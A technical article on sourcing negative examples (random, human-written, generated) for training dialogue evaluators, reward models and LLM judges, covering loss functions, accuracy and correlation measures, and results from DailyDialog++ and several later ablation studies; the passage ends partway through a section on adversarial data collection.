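# Choosing negative examples for fine-tuned evaluators: random, human-written and LLM-generated

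## What a learned evaluator is and why it needs bad examples

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that has learned from examples to score or classify the quality of a text. It takes a context (a conversation, question or prompt) and a response, and returns the kind of judgement a human reader would give: a number, a label such as "relevant", or a written verdict. Developers want such models because human judges are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics based on fixed formulas work badly on open conversation. BLEU, the best known of these metrics, counts the word sequences that a response shares with a reference answer, but two good replies to the same remark may share none.

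In dialogue research, evaluators usually grade chatbots. They can also choose among answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes, say, 16 candidate replies to one prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user gets only the top one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for such evaluators, also lists filtering training data as a use. Evaluators probably matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes responses, an evaluator known as a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A fault that the evaluator misses does more damage here than in grading, because training can push the language model towards that fault.

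### Three forms and their training objectives

The simplest learned evaluator is a binary classifier of context and response. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, built one called DEB on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. DEB joins context and response into one sequence, BERT turns the sequence into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a probability *p* that the response is a valid continuation. Each training example carries a label *y*, which is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

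$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

If the classifier gives a response *p* = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the response is good and 2.30 when it is bad. Training needs negatives, meaning responses labelled as bad for their context. If every example has *y* = 1, the second term of the formula is always zero, so a model can reach zero loss by outputting *p* = 1 for every input, including gibberish, and adding more good examples would not correct this.

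A reward model of the standard kind outputs a single number, *r*, with no fixed scale. Its training data are triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. Suppose every item *i* has a hidden strength *s<sub>i</sub>* > 0, and a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability *s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*). Write each strength as *e* to the power of a score *r*, divide top and bottom by the winner's strength, and the probability becomes σ(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Training then maximises the probability of the preferences in the data, which is the same as minimising

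$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The size of each training update also depends on the gap, through the factor 1 − σ(gap). This factor is 0.5 for a pair that the model scores equally and 0.018 for a pair that it already separates by 4 points, so the second pair affects the model about one twenty-eighth as much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as an implicit form of hard-example mining, but it works only if the data contain hard examples. A rejected response that is obviously bad soon stops contributing. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), argues from the mathematics, rather than from experiments, that a reward model trained only on obviously bad rejections may pick up coarse preferences about format or refusal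 and miss subtle untruths.

The newest form is a language model fine-tuned to write its verdict, which researchers call an LLM judge or a generative reward model. In the usual set-up, as Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, define it, the judge receives a question and two responses and produces an optional explanation followed by the name of the better response. The most direct loss, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, set beside the Bradley–Terry one, is the negative log-probability of the correct verdict:

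$$L = -\log \pi(\text{correct verdict} \mid \text{instructions, question, response A, response B})$$

Here π is the probability that the judge assigns to a piece of text. To train the explanation as well, developers often have a stronger model write many judgements, keep those that reach the right verdict, and fine-tune the judge on them. By 2026, the dominant method was reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the final verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

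That reward doesn't depend on how the judge reached its verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a judge that writes its own criteria, rules on each one, and then picks a winner. Training on the final verdict alone raised the judge's accuracy in picking the winner from 72.75% to 74.93%, but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.62% to 54.28%. A judge can pick a winner by length or style and fill in the reasons afterwards. If the losing answers in its training pairs are shorter or clumsier than the winning ones, this reward does nothing to discourage that, so the choice of losing answers matters for judges too.

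### Where the bad responses come from

Ordinary data do not include bad examples. A conversation log records what somebody said next, and a collection of questions records the accepted answers, but neither contains the bad replies that people could have given. Sai and colleagues found that the existing dialogue datasets had one relevant response per context and no irrelevant ones. Preference data contain rejected responses, but only because somebody produced two candidates and somebody compared them. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, treat the cost of those human comparisons as the main bottleneck in reward modelling.

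Anyone who trains an evaluator needs a source of negative examples. Suppose a friend writes, "My flight lands at eleven at night. Will the trains still be running?" A good response would be "Yes, the last one leaves after midnight." Bad responses could be picked at random, written by people or generated by an LLM.

| Source of the negative | Response | Why it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "Blue curtains would suit your kitchen better." | It belongs to another conversation |
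| Human-written | "I train at night too; running is easier then." | It reuses the friend's words in another sense |
| Generated | "The trains on that line were repainted last spring." | It stays on the topic and leaves the question unanswered |

A random negative is a response taken from a different, randomly chosen context and labelled as bad. Producing one takes almost no effort. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) used only random negatives to train *RUBER*, an early chatbot evaluator. For each real query and reply, they drew another reply from the training set and, without using any human ratings, trained the model to score the real one higher by a fixed margin.

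The reply about running at night is a hard negative, a bad response that resembles a good one, usually because it shares words or a topic with the context. Papers on dialogue call this an adversarial negative. Sai and colleagues had annotators write such responses for the dataset DailyDialog++. A hard negative produced by a program or language model is a generated negative. Reward-model research uses them too. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), a paper on evaluating long-form writing, describes preference pairs built by dropping requirements from the instructions, without humans comparing the results.

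Each source can also produce a false negative, an acceptable response labelled "bad". If the random draw had turned up "I'm not sure, let me look it up", that reply would have answered the friend's question quite well. Sai and colleagues left out short, generic replies for this reason, then asked annotators to check 500 of their random negatives. The annotators confirmed 95% as irrelevant. Harder negatives may well make the problem worse, because a response that is closer to a good one is more likely to be good itself. *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues* (2022), a study of systems that search for a fitting reply, proposes this as a hypothesis.

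The source of the negative examples matters because an evaluator may not recognise a kind of bad output that was missing from its training. *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (2020), which introduced the dialogue evaluator MAUDE, gives a clear example. When the only negatives in training were replies with damaged syntax, MAUDE gave utterances picked at random from other conversations an average score of 0.97 out of 1. When the negatives were instead well-formed replies with the wrong meaning, the average fell to 0.39. In the first case the model had apparently learned to detect broken sentences, which random utterances are not.

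### Two yardsticks: accuracy and correlation

A classifier's accuracy is the share of responses it correctly labels as good or bad, usually with a score of 0.5 as the cutoff. For reward models and judges, accuracy is the share of comparisons in which they pick the better response. Guessing therefore yields 50% with two candidates and 25% in *RewardBench 2*, which mostly compares one correct response with three wrong ones.

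Correlation with human ratings measures how closely the evaluator's scores rise and fall with the scores that people give to the same responses. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. With evaluator scores *s*, human ratings *h*, and a bar for the mean,

$$r = \frac{\sum (s-\bar{s})(h-\bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum (s-\bar{s})^2 \, \sum (h-\bar{h})^2}}$$

Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then calculates the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When there are no ties, it reduces to ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a response's two ranks and *n* is the number of responses. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation (for Pearson, no straight-line relation).

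Here are five invented replies to the friend at the airport, with human ratings from 1 to 5 and the scores of two invented evaluators. The first four replies count as good and the last as bad.

| Response | Human rating | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the last one leaves after midnight." | 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "Yes, the trains go on until one." | 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| "Most night trains will run, but check first." | 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
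| "I hope the trains will still be running." | 2 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| "Blue curtains would suit your kitchen better." | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Evaluator A scores the four good replies above 0.5 and the bad one below, so its accuracy is 100%. Its mean score is 0.68, and the mean human rating is 3. The products of the deviations from these means are −0.26, −0.03, 0, −0.27 and 0.46, which add up to −0.10. Dividing by √(0.158 × 10) ≈ 1.26 gives a Pearson's *r* of −0.08. The rank differences are 3, 1, −1, −3 and 0, and their squares add up to 20, which gives a Spearman's ρ of 0. Evaluator B scores all five replies below 0.5, so it gets only the bad one right and its accuracy is 20%, but its Pearson correlation is 0.99 and its Spearman correlation is 1.

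Evaluator B is easy to fix, because moving its threshold to 0.17 makes its accuracy perfect. Evaluator A has a more serious fault. Its scores rise with the number of different words that a reply repeats from the friend's message (one, two, three, six and none, from top to bottom). This is enough to reject a random negative, but the human-written negative about running at night shares three words with the message, so Evaluator A would score it about 0.80 and classify it as good.

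Something like this happens with real evaluators. Sai and colleagues trained four of them with random negatives and tested each in both ways:

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.67% | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| RUBER | 78.18% | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.36% | 0.265 | 0.256 |
| DEB | 88.27% | 0.440 | 0.523 |

BERT+DNN, a small network on top of fixed BERT vectors, classified 74.67% of responses correctly, but its scores had essentially no correlation with human ratings. Part of that gap may come from the test material. The accuracy figures come from human-written good replies and random negatives, while the correlations come from replies that five chatbots wrote for 100 contexts, each rated by five annotators from 0 to 3. The four evaluators ranked in the same order on both measures, so accuracy was still a useful guide, but BERT+DNN's accuracy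 gave no indication that its correlation would be near zero. Malik and colleagues similarly warn that the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy will not necessarily produce the best language model when it supplies the reward in training.

An evaluator's correlation with human ratings should also be compared with the correlation between human raters, because people do not agree perfectly with one another. In the original test of RUBER, nine volunteers rated the replies of two Chinese chatbots, and the average Pearson correlation between raters was 0.49 for one chatbot and 0.47 for the other. The part of RUBER trained on random negatives scored nearly as high, at 0.43 and 0.41. The same design scored the 0.111 shown in the table when it was retrained on English conversations and tested on other chatbots. A correlation of 0.4 can therefore be close to human agreement on one dataset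 and well below it on another, so two evaluators can be compared fairly only on the same responses, rated by the same people.

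## Training on random negatives, human-written negatives, or both

Evaluator A, the hypothetical one that counted repeated words, could reject the random negative about curtains but not the human-written one about running at night. Overlap in words or topic is a shortcut here, a surface feature that predicts the training label but is not the quality the label stands for.

### Why random negatives leave the shortcut in place

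A classifier such as DEB first computes a raw score *z*, which can be any number, and turns it into a probability *p* = σ(*z*). For a negative, the cross-entropy loss is −log(1 − *p*). Training changes the model's weights in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to *z*, which is

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p$$

The push that a negative exerts on the model therefore equals the model's current score for it. A hard negative scored 0.70 exerts 35 times as large a push as a random negative scored 0.02. So a classifier, like a reward model, soon learns very little from obviously bad negatives.

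The two kinds of negatives also affect different weights. Suppose an evaluator scores a reply on only two features, each 0 or 1: whether the reply shares the context's topic, and whether it answers the question. Its raw score is *z* = 4.75 × topic + 3.05 × answer − 3.9.

| Reply | Topic | Answer | Score *p* | Push on topic weight | Push on answer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the last one leaves after midnight." (good) | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | up 0.02 | up 0.02 |
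| "Blue curtains would suit your kitchen better." (random negative) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | none | none |
| "I train at night too; running is easier then." (hard negative) | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | down 0.70 | none |

The good reply changes both weights by the same amount, and the random negative changes neither (it lowers only the constant, −3.9). Training on these two kinds of reply therefore leaves the gap between the weights unchanged, so the topic weight keeps any lead it started with. The hard negative lowers the topic weight and leaves the answer weight unchanged. This also lowers the good reply's score, and training on the good reply then raises both weights again. Over many steps, the evaluator's score comes to depend mostly on the answer feature.

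Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, proved a version of this for the Bradley–Terry loss. Their scorer predicts which of two statements a person would agree with more, by comparing each one with something that the person wrote. They split the gap between the preferred and the rejected statement into a part that comes from stance, Δ<sub>S</sub>, and a part that comes from wording and style, Δ<sub>T</sub>, which the scorer multiplies by a weight λ. Ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1. The expected loss is

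$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_S - \lambda \Delta_T}\right)\right]$$

If the rejected statements are hard, meaning that for any given stances the wording favours the rejected one on average, then by the theorem *R*(λ) is lower than *R*(1) whenever 0 ≤ λ < 1. The proof starts from the slope of *R* at λ = 0, which is the average of −Δ<sub>T</sub> / (1 + *e*<sup>Δ<sub>S</sub></sup>). This slope is positive because Δ<sub>T</sub> is negative on average for any fixed Δ<sub>S</sub>. *R* is also convex, so its slope stays positive up to λ = 1, and lowering λ within this range lowers the loss.

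A positive slope at zero means that the loss keeps falling as λ drops below zero, where the scorer treats shared wording as a sign that a statement is bad. Blair and colleagues stopped training early to avoid this. An evaluator trained only on hard negatives might similarly accept the reply about curtains because that reply repeats nothing from the context.

### The DailyDialog++ experiments

Sai and colleagues trained each of five evaluators in three ways: with random negatives, with human-written negatives, and with both. They then measured accuracy on two test sets, which mixed good replies with one kind of negative each. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on the set with random negatives, and the second is accuracy on the set with human-written ones.

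| Evaluator | Trained on random | Trained on human-written | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor | 73.40% / 67.57% | 69.89% / 75.92% | 72.77% / 74.55% |
| BERT+DNN | 74.67% / 60.14% | 60.49% / 87.67% | 73.87% / 86.61% |
| RUBER | 78.18% / 64.96% | 70.82% / 76.50% | 75.11% / 83.88% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.35% / 68.94% | 63.99% / 90.49% | 79.91% / 86.54% |
| DEB | 88.29% / 66.75% | 86.24% / 82.04% | 88.67% / 92.65% |

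(The BERT regressor differs from the others in that it compares the response with a reference reply.)

Every evaluator trained on random negatives did worse on human-written ones, and the accuracy figures understate how much worse. Half of the test replies are good, so accuracy is the average of the share of good replies that the evaluator accepts and the share of bad replies that it rejects. DEB accepted 87.9% of the good replies and had an overall accuracy of 66.75%, so it rejected only 45.6% of the human-written negatives, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. BERT+DNN accepted 93.5% of the good replies and, by the same arithmetic, rejected only about 27% of the human-written negatives.

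Training on more random negatives did little to improve DEB's accuracy on human-written ones. Before fine-tuning on DailyDialog++, DEB had an extra stage of training on 654 million context–response pairs from Reddit and an equal number of random negatives. Sai and colleagues found that this stage raised accuracy on random negatives from 72.65% to 84.16%, but on human-written negatives only from 58.10% to 59.82%. Fine-tuning on DailyDialog++ with random negatives then raised accuracy on the human-written ones to 66.75%, which suggests that random negatives can help somewhat with hard ones. However, that gain may come more from the good replies, since DailyDialog++ has five for each context.

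Some direct evidence also suggests that DEB relied on topic words. It still accepted 60.1% of good replies when Sai and colleagues deleted everything except the nouns, and 60.0% when they reversed the word order. I would expect a model that had learned what answers a question to reject most of both kinds of altered reply. The other evaluators had different weaknesses. BERT+DNN, for example, rejected every noun-only reply but accepted 80.4% of the reversed ones.

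Training on human-written negatives alone reversed the problem. BERT+DNN rose to 87.67% on human-written negatives but fell to 60.49% on random ones, and RUBER-Large fell from 82.35% to 63.99%. The evaluators may have learned to treat words shared with the context as a sign of a bad reply, a problem Blair and colleagues guarded against. They may also have relied partly on length, since the human-written negatives average 13.8 words and the good replies 10.13. Length would not help them identify random negatives, which are ordinary replies to other contexts. Sai and colleagues did not test either explanation.

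DEB fell only two points on random negatives, from 88.29% to 86.24%. Its Reddit training probably kept the drop small, since even the "human-written only" version had already trained on hundreds of millions of random negatives. That can't fully explain the result, because RUBER-Large had also trained on Reddit data with random negatives, though on a much smaller sample of 20 million contexts.

Training on both kinds of negatives gave all five evaluators their best average accuracy across the two tests. Compared with training on random negatives alone, the average rose by 3 points for the BERT regressor and by 13 for DEB. Three of the five scored slightly lower on each test than the version trained only on that test's kind of negative. DEB did not score lower on either test, and adding random negatives to the human-written ones raised its accuracy on the human-written test from 82.04% to 92.65%.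 Some of that gain may come from quantity, because a context with five negatives of each kind has twice as many as a context with five of one kind. The experiment had no control with equal numbers.

### How few hard negatives are enough

Sai and colleagues also started with DEB's random-negative training set and gradually added human-written negatives. Adding the first 1%, five negatives for each of 100 contexts, raised the share of human-written negatives that DEB identified from 45.6% to 70.85%.

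The remaining 99% must have added at least 14 points more. With the full set, accuracy on the human-written test was 92.65%, so even if DEB accepted every good reply, it must have rejected at least 85.3% of the negatives. The later examples still helped, but each one helped far less than each of the first 500. Accuracy on random negatives fell slightly as the number of hard ones grew, and DEB rejected slightly more good replies when it had seen only a few hard negatives.

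Large gradients explain part of this steep start, since DEB was scoring more than half of the hard negatives above 0.5, and each of those caused a large update to its weights. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found a similar jump on multiple-choice science questions, where increasing the number of wrong answers in training from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 points. They argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much information about new questions, so the model must already have had the knowledge and only learned to use it. The same may be true of DEB, although nobody has tested that.

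### What happens to the embeddings

Before DEB gives its verdict, it represents each context and response as a vector. Sai and colleagues checked whether good and bad replies to the same context had vectors pointing in different directions. Their measure was conicity, the average cosine similarity between the vectors in a set *V* and the mean of the set:

$$\text{conicity}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \cos(v, \bar{v})$$

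If all the vectors point the same way, conicity is 1. Two vectors of equal length at right angles have a conicity of cos 45° ≈ 0.71. Lower values mean the vectors are more spread out.

| Set of replies to one context | After Reddit training only | After fine-tuning on DailyDialog++ |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Good and random negatives | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Good and human-written negatives | 0.74 | 0.35 |

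Before fine-tuning, adding human-written negatives to the good replies spread the set out much less than adding random negatives did, so the human-written ones were closer to the good replies. After fine-tuning, both kinds were about equally far from the good replies, which were still close together. However, conicity measures the spread of the whole set, which can also increase because the negatives are far from each other. The values are also averages over many contexts, so individual human-written negatives can still be among the good replies.

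### Language models that need no such training

Large language models can reject most of these hard negatives without fine-tuning. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prompted several models from 2023 and 2024 to classify DailyDialog++ replies. GPT-4 rejected 97.40% of the human-written negatives but accepted only 80.43% of the good replies, for an overall accuracy of 88.91%. Claude 3 and Gemini showed almost the same pattern. By contrast, after training on random negatives, DEB accepted most good replies but also too many bad ones.

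Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, with 66 million parameters, on good replies and hard negatives. The model combined a distance between context and response with a classification probability. It accepted 91.83% of the good replies and rejected 90.28% of the negatives, for an overall accuracy of 91.05%. A small evaluator trained on suitable negatives could therefore match a far larger model on this task in 2025, though language models have improved a great deal since. The comparison did not include random negatives, so we can't tell whether the small model shared BERT+DNN's weakness.

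### The missing comparison with human ratings

All the DailyDialog++ results so far are accuracies. Sai and colleagues measured correlation with human ratings only for evaluators fine-tuned on random negatives, not for those fine-tuned on human-written negatives or on both.

They instead varied the rest of DEB's training. Without the Reddit stage, its Pearson correlation fell from 0.440 to 0.356 and its Spearman from 0.523 to 0.295. Without fine-tuning on DailyDialog++, the figures were 0.274 and 0.337. They also compared average scores for whole chatbots and got a Pearson correlation of 0.973, but they considered it unreliable because it was based on only five chatbots.

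The missing result is hard to predict. Chatbots produce replies that stay on topic but miss the point, and an evaluator that catches them should agree better with people. But the annotators rated how human-like each reply was, considering fluency and coherence. A chatbot reply can be dull or slightly incoherent without resembling a sentence someone wrote to reuse the context's words in the wrong sense. Later dialogue research, discussed below under automatically generated negatives, compared evaluators against 1,500 human ratings.

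### Recent ablations outside dialogue

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 varied the difficulty of the negatives in other kinds of evaluator. In all four, harder negatives worked better, but the studies measured different things.

Hamdan and Yuret's evaluator picks answers to multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, and scored each candidate answer by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. They compared three sources of wrong answers: the other options for the same question, answers to different science questions, and unrelated texts about everyday activities. Other options for the same question worked best, with 81% accuracy, and answers to different questions came second. The unrelated texts gave about 70%, compared with 66% for a model trained only on correct answers. Of the three sources, the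 unrelated texts are the closest to random negatives, so this is evidence that random negatives are worth using when nothing better is available.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) trained an encoder to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact, in order to find unreliable answers. A language model answers the same question 20 times, and if the answers disagree, the method flags the model as uncertain. They evaluated the method using AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5.

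| Training of the encoder | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the same question as negatives | 0.759 |
| Answers to different questions as negatives | 0.705 |
| No extra training | 0.679 |
| Matching answers only, no negatives | 0.650 |

Random negatives produced about a third of the improvement that hard negatives did. On one dataset, VizWiz, they left the encoder slightly worse than no training (AUROC of 0.697 against 0.705). Hoche and colleagues attribute the difference to topic, because an encoder can separate answers to different questions without using the facts in them. Their loss function makes this worse, because a negative stops contributing once its similarity to the correct answer is 0.2 below that of the matching answer. The averages cover 18 combinations of model and dataset, which makes the result fairly solid, but another language model decided which answers were wrong.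 AUROC here measures error detection, not agreement with human ratings.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HNR-DAC*, trained a reranker for checking scientific claims. It takes a claim and the paper the claim cites, and ranks the paper's paragraphs by how well they serve as evidence. They compared training on random negatives from the cited paper with training on hard negatives, the wrong paragraphs that an untrained reranker had scored highest. With 5 negatives for each correct paragraph, the share of claims for which a correct paragraph ranked first was 26.26 percentage points higher with hard negatives than with random ones. With 15 negatives, the difference was 30.17 points.

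These differences are very large, especially since the "random" paragraphs came from the same paper, so they already shared the claim's general topic. But the test had only 179 claims, so a difference of 30.17 points is 54 claims. The better ranking also mattered less in the complete system. Once the classifier that judges each claim was trained on retrieved paragraphs, adding the hard-negative reranker raised the overall score only from 94.76% to 95.13%.

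Blair and colleagues' study is the most relevant to human judgement because they tested their scorer on real votes from online discussions. They had language models write the training statements. The negatives reversed the original statement's stance, with hard ones keeping its wording and easy ones using different words. The preferred statements expressed the same opinion as the original, using its wording in the easy version and new words in the hard one.

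| Preferred statement | Rejected statement | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on hard test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Easy | Hard | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard | Easy | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy | Easy | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No extra training | | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Replacing easy negatives with hard ones added 2.5 points on human votes, regardless of which kind of preferred statement they were paired with, and 6 to 8 points on the hard test cases. A developer who looked only at the hard test cases would overestimate the benefit on human votes by a factor of two or three. Hard preferred statements also helped, so the negatives are only part of what makes a training pair informative.

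Some of the gap comes from the training settings, which Blair and colleagues had chosen for the hard pairs. When they tuned the settings for a similar set of easy pairs, accuracy on human votes reached 67.0%, against 68.6% for the hard pairs. On three surveys where people had rated statements from 0 to 6, training on hard pairs raised the Spearman correlation from 0.436 to 0.614, from 0.415 to 0.544, and from 0.254 to 0.385. These gains are relative to no training, so they don't isolate the effect of hard negatives.

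### How to mix the two kinds

None of these four studies tested a mixture of random and hard negatives. The evidence on mixing comes from Sai and colleagues and from work on search and personalisation, where developers have had problems training on hard negatives alone. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), which covers a system that ranks legal documents, reports that training on only the hardest negatives was unstable, so the system's developers added medium and easy ones.

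*Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025), a paper on ranking text and images, uses equal numbers of random and hard negatives, on the grounds that very easy negatives don't prepare the model for difficult cases and very difficult ones are often false negatives. This is a sensible reason to mix the two, but it doesn't show that one-to-one is the best ratio.

*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) compared ratios of hard to random negatives. In each training example, a judge model ranked candidates that included eight negatives, of which two, four or six were hard and the rest random. Going from two hard negatives to four produced most of the improvement on every task. Using six brought no further improvement and made most results very slightly worse. The paper attributes this to errors in the automatic method for deciding which negatives are hard.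 Negatives written and checked by people should have fewer such errors, so the best share of hard negatives could be higher for them.

An even split is a reasonable starting point for a dialogue evaluator when hard negatives are plentiful. When they are expensive, DEB's results support adding the few that are available, since its first 500 hard negatives raised detection by 25 points despite being a tiny fraction of the training data.

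## Having people write hard negatives

In DailyDialog++, one person wrote each hard negative, two others validated it, and a fourth gave it a final check. Other projects have had people write against a live model, edit a machine's draft or damage a good answer, and some of these projects published how much time or money this took.

### The DailyDialog++ procedure

Sai and colleagues started from DailyDialog, a set of about 13,000 conversations on everyday topics such as work, health and tourism. They removed duplicates and divided conversations of eight or more turns into shorter pieces. Each piece became a context, on average 3.3 turns and 45 words long. In-house annotators then produced the hard negatives in this order:

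1. Two or three annotators saw each context. They picked words from it and wrote one to three responses each that used those words but did not fit the conversation.
2. Two other annotators validated every response. They deleted or rewrote any that would pass as a reply, and any borderline ones.
3. One more person checked that the response was irrelevant, grammatical and deliberately close to the context.

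The writers could use a word directly or indirectly. Using it indirectly meant using a synonym, an antonym, a homonym, part of the word, or another word that often occurs near it, as "flexibility" and "injuries" do near "acrobatics".

The dataset has five hard negatives for each of 11,429 contexts, or 57,145 in all. Its other 7,642 contexts have only good replies. Sai and colleagues did not report writing time, pay or the share of responses that the validators dropped. That share would understate how many drafts were faulty, because the validators repaired some of them.

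In the example they published, one speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, calls it "a piece of cake" and adds "believe it or not". The other speaker thinks this is impossible. The boaster asks whether that means the 30 push-ups, and the other says yes. One good reply is "Start your timer, here we go." The annotators wrote these five bad ones:

| Hard negative | What it takes from the context |
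|---|---|
| "Push up the window and look out for a minute" | "Push up" in another sense, and "minute" |
| "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" | The idiom, taken literally |
| A remark about enjoying the show *Ripley's Believe It or Not* | The phrase, as a title, and "impossible" |
| "I have enough time for my treadmill exercises" | The topics of exercise and time |
| "Are you asking me to do 40 squats?" | A different exercise and a different number |

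The first three are puns, which would fool an evaluator that counts shared words but hardly any human readers. The last two share almost no words with the context and rely on its topic instead. The one about squats is close to something a person might say as a joke or after mishearing, so it is the kind of case the validators had to judge.

### What the instructions leave out

The five negatives leave out three kinds of mistake that real dialogue systems make. None contradicts what the boaster said earlier, as "I have never managed a single push-up" would. None belongs to the wrong speaker, as "I still don't believe you can do it" would, and none is ungrammatical.

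Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, sorted the errors in system replies and in DailyDialog++ into seven types. They found no broken language in DailyDialog++, which is unsurprising because the final checker rejected ungrammatical responses. They also examined 200 contexts where at least one evaluator had accepted a hard negative. For most evaluators, the errors missed most often were replies that didn't follow from the context and replies with contradictory or extraneous details. The second type combines contradictions with details that are merely out of place, so the analysis doesn't show how many contradictions the annotators wrote.

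Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to reproduce machines' mistakes, especially broken sentences, replies from the wrong speaker and replies that take the wrong approach, such as "Ok, great work" to someone who can't find the paper clips. A simpler explanation is that the annotators followed their instructions, which called for shared words and irrelevance but not for these mistakes.

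Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, asked crowdworkers to make a specific mistake. The crowdworkers read part of a conversation and continued it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said. Each writer first had to pass a test on five dialogues, and could contribute at most 20 examples so that one person's habits wouldn't dominate the data. They wrote 17,713 contradictions. For the development and test sets, the researchers kept only the 4,121 examples on which three other people all agreed. They did not verify the training examples.

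A detector trained on this data reached 93.2% accuracy on human-written contradictions and 84.7% on conversations between people and chatbots. It compared the last message with each of the speaker's earlier messages separately. A second detector, which read the whole conversation at once, scored higher on the human-written test (96.9%) but much lower on the chatbot conversations (70.0%).

A further test by Nie and colleagues suggests why. They deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, which removed the contradiction, but the second detector still labelled about two thirds of these conversations as contradictory. It had apparently learned to recognise how people write when they contradict themselves on purpose. The non-contradictory examples came from ordinary conversations, so any trace of deliberate writing predicted the label. Human-written negatives can therefore introduce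 a new shortcut even when they remove an existing one.

Contradictions written on request are also more obvious than natural ones. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) took responses in which at least one checker had seen a contradiction and measured how often two other checkers agreed. The two agreed on 78.4% of the responses written by Nie and colleagues' crowdworkers, but on only 30.4% of those written by chatbots. An evaluator trained on the crowdworkers' responses therefore sees few of the unclear cases that chatbots produce. Annotators also struggle to write good self-contradictions without repeating themselves, according to *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024), whose dataset uses ChatGPT instead.

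### Writing against a live model

Writers can also search for the model's weaknesses interactively. They submit an example, see the model's output at once, and earn a bonus if it is wrong. For a dialogue evaluator, they would rewrite a bad reply until the evaluator wrongly rates it as good.

The main experiments with writing examples against a live model come from question answering and from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text implies a given statement. The writers composed questions and statements rather than bad replies, so the results apply to evaluators only by analogy. This method also makes checking more important, because the model can appear to be wrong when the writer has made the mistake. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which describes three rounds of such collection, notes that writing without a live model is probably cheaper for this reason.

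*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) provides the cleanest comparison because it randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool a BERT model, another wrote questions to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, and each worker wrote five questions for each passage they saw.

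Writers were paid $0.15 per question, in sets of five that took two to three minutes in pilot studies, plus another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. Separate workers checked about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of those checked were invalid. The researchers gave no overall rejection rate. The whole project, including pilots, took seven months and cost about $50,000 for just over 150,000 questions.

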